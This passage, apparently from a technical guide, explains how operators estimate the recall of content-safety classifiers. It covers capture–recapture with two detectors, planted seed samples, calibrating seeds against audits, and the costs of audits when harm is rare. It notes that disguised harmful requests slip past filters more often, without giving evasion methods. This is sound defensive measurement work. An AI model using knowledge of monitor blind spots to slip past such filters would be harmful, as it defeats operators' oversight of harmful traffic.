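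The calculation also assumes that a message caught by one detector is no more likely than other harmful messages to be caught by the other. Two safety classifiers will usually violate this, because both find blunt requests easier than disguised ones. Say there are 800 blunt requests and 200 disguised ones. The filter catches 95% of the blunt requests and 40% of the disguised ones, and the second classifier catches 75% and 10%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, the results are:

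| | Blunt | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the filter | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Caught by the second classifier | 600 | 20 | 620 |
| Caught by both | 570 | 8 | 578 |

The estimate is 840 × 620 / 578 = 901 harmful requests. The two classifiers found 882 between them, so the operator thinks both missed 19 requests, when they both missed 118. The filter's recall appears to be 93% but is actually 84%.

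Agarwal and colleagues reject capture–recapture for a similar reason when the two searches are expert audits and user appeals against wrongful removals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail the audit and to attract an appeal. Adding detectors does not reliably fix the problem. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) used capture–recapture to map internet connections from several monitoring points, which could not be assumed to be independent. Statistical models that combined more than two monitors performed significantly worse than the median of the estimates from pairs of monitors.

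When the overlap is small, the estimate also changes a lot with each shared item. If two searches find 20 and 15 items with 3 in common, the estimated total is 100, but with 2 in common it is 150 and with 4 it is 75. Webster and Kemp found substantial errors in some published results that relied on the standard formulas.

Replacing the second detector with a random sample solves the independence problem. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes this for counting infections in a closed community where people who feel at risk volunteer for tests. The organisers also test a random sample of residents, chosen without regard to who volunteered. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) stresses that the random sample's results must be obtained independently of the volunteers'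 results.

To apply capture–recapture to a filter, reviewers would label a random sample of messages without seeing the filter's verdicts. On the platform with 1,000,000 messages, they might find 100 harmful messages in a sample of 10,000, 72 of which the filter had flagged. If the filter flagged 7,200 harmful messages in total, the estimated number of harmful messages is 7,200 × 100 / 72 = 10,000, and the filter's estimated native recall is 72%. Used this way, capture–recapture measures recall on a random sample.

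### Seeds as marked animals

Seeding is the version of capture–recapture in which the tester makes the marks, as in Mills's method of planting faults in software. With 200 seeds, of which the classifier catches 180 along with 900 native positives, the formula gives

200 × 1,080 / 180 = 1,200

Subtracting the 200 seeds leaves 1,000 harmful inputs, the same answer as dividing 900 by the recovery rate.

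Biologists tag animals that already live in the population, whereas a tester plants new samples. This is like estimating the number of wild trout in a lake by releasing tagged hatchery trout. If the hatchery trout are easier to net, the estimate is too low. Planting samples avoids the bias that comes from relying on another classifier, but the tester has to assume that the planted samples are as easy to detect as the harmful ones already there.

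| Method | Cost | Access to user data | Kinds of harm it can find | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Expert time at first, then cheap to repeat | Little or none | Only kinds the tester includes | Seeds are easier or harder to catch than native positives |
| Plain random sample | Very high when harm is rare | People read ordinary messages | Any kind that reviewers recognise | Reviewers find too few misses |
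| Stratified or weighted sample | Often a quarter to a half less | People read ordinary messages, mostly suspicious ones | Any kind that reviewers recognise | A few low-scoring finds dominate the estimate |
| Language model as reference | Low per message | A model reads many messages and people read a few | Kinds that the model recognises | The model and the classifier overlook the same harm |
| Two detectors | A second detector, and review of its flags | People read flagged messages | Kinds that at least one detector can catch | Both detectors miss the same inputs |
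| Confirmed user reports | Low | People read reported messages | Kinds that users notice and report | Most misses go unreported, so recall has only an upper limit |

### Calibrating seeds against real traffic

Auditing a sample of real traffic gives the best evidence about recall but takes many hours, while an operator can run seeds every day. It is sensible to audit real traffic occasionally and use seeds to track changes between audits.

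Suppose the platform with 72% native recall also planted 500 seeds in January, the month of its audit, and caught 90% of them. Then *R_n* / *R_s* is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, with an interval from about 0.73 to 0.87. In February the platform catches 84% of new seeds of the same kind, and reviewers confirm 6,720 native catches. From the seeds alone, the operator would estimate 6,720 / 0.84 = 8,000 harmful messages. With the ratio from the audit, the operator estimates native recall at 0.80 × 84% = 67.2% and the total at 6,720 / 0.672 = 10,000.

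The interval for that total is roughly 9,100 to 11,100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the audit, so planting more seeds would not help much. Another way to write the calculation is

native recall now = native recall at the audit × (recovery rate now / recovery rate at the audit)

The seeds now only have to become easier or harder to catch by the same proportion as native positives. This is a weaker requirement than being equally easy to catch, but it can still fail. If users adopt a new disguise in February, native recall can fall while the recovery rate stays the same. Retraining can also change the ratio between the two. Karne's retrained classifier improved greatly on new requests written like its training examples, but not on harmful prompts from elsewhere. An operator who applied the old ratio after such a change would greatly overestimate native recall.

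The operator should repeat the audit after replacing or retraining the classifier, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. Stable ratios over several audits would be some evidence for using the latest one. If the ratio was 0.80 in January and 0.65 in June, the operator should report a range for the months in between. When replacing the seeds, the tester should run the old and new sets in the same month, so that a difference in their difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the classifier.

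Each category should have its own ratio where possible. Seeds can also test routes where privacy agreements prevent people from reading messages, but a ratio measured on consumer traffic may not hold for customers with those agreements.

### When harm is too rare for an audit

An audit works only if reviewers can find enough misses. If native recall is *R* and reviewers find *m* misses in a random sample of the unflagged stream, the standard error of recall is about *R*(1 − *R*) / √*m*. At a recall of 90%, nine misses give a standard error of 3 points, or a margin of about 6. This is a planning figure, since intervals based on so few misses are lopsided. The labels needed to find nine are:

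| Harmful share of traffic | Random labels | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000,000 | 75,000 |

Stratified sampling might halve these numbers, or cut them further if the scoring classifier is very good. Many operators could then afford an audit if harm makes up 1% of traffic. At 0.1% an audit is a major project, and at 0.01% human labelling is impractical for almost anyone. A low-traffic product may have fewer than nine misses in total.

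A language model could read 900,000 messages for roughly $440, at Clio's 2024 cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, people would have about 900 false alarms to review, which would take less than eight hours. But they would see only the misses that the model flagged. If it found six of the nine, recall would appear to be 93% instead of 90%, and if it failed on the same messages as the classifier, it might find none. The confirmed misses would still set an upper limit on recall in that sample.

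For requests about biological weapons, which may be rarer still, an operator usually can't measure *R_n* / *R_s*. Using the ratio from a common category such as harassment would be a guess, because weapons requests may come from different users with different reasons to disguise them. The operator can still use seeds to notice when the filter changes, but can't convert the recovery rate into native recall without a measured ratio.
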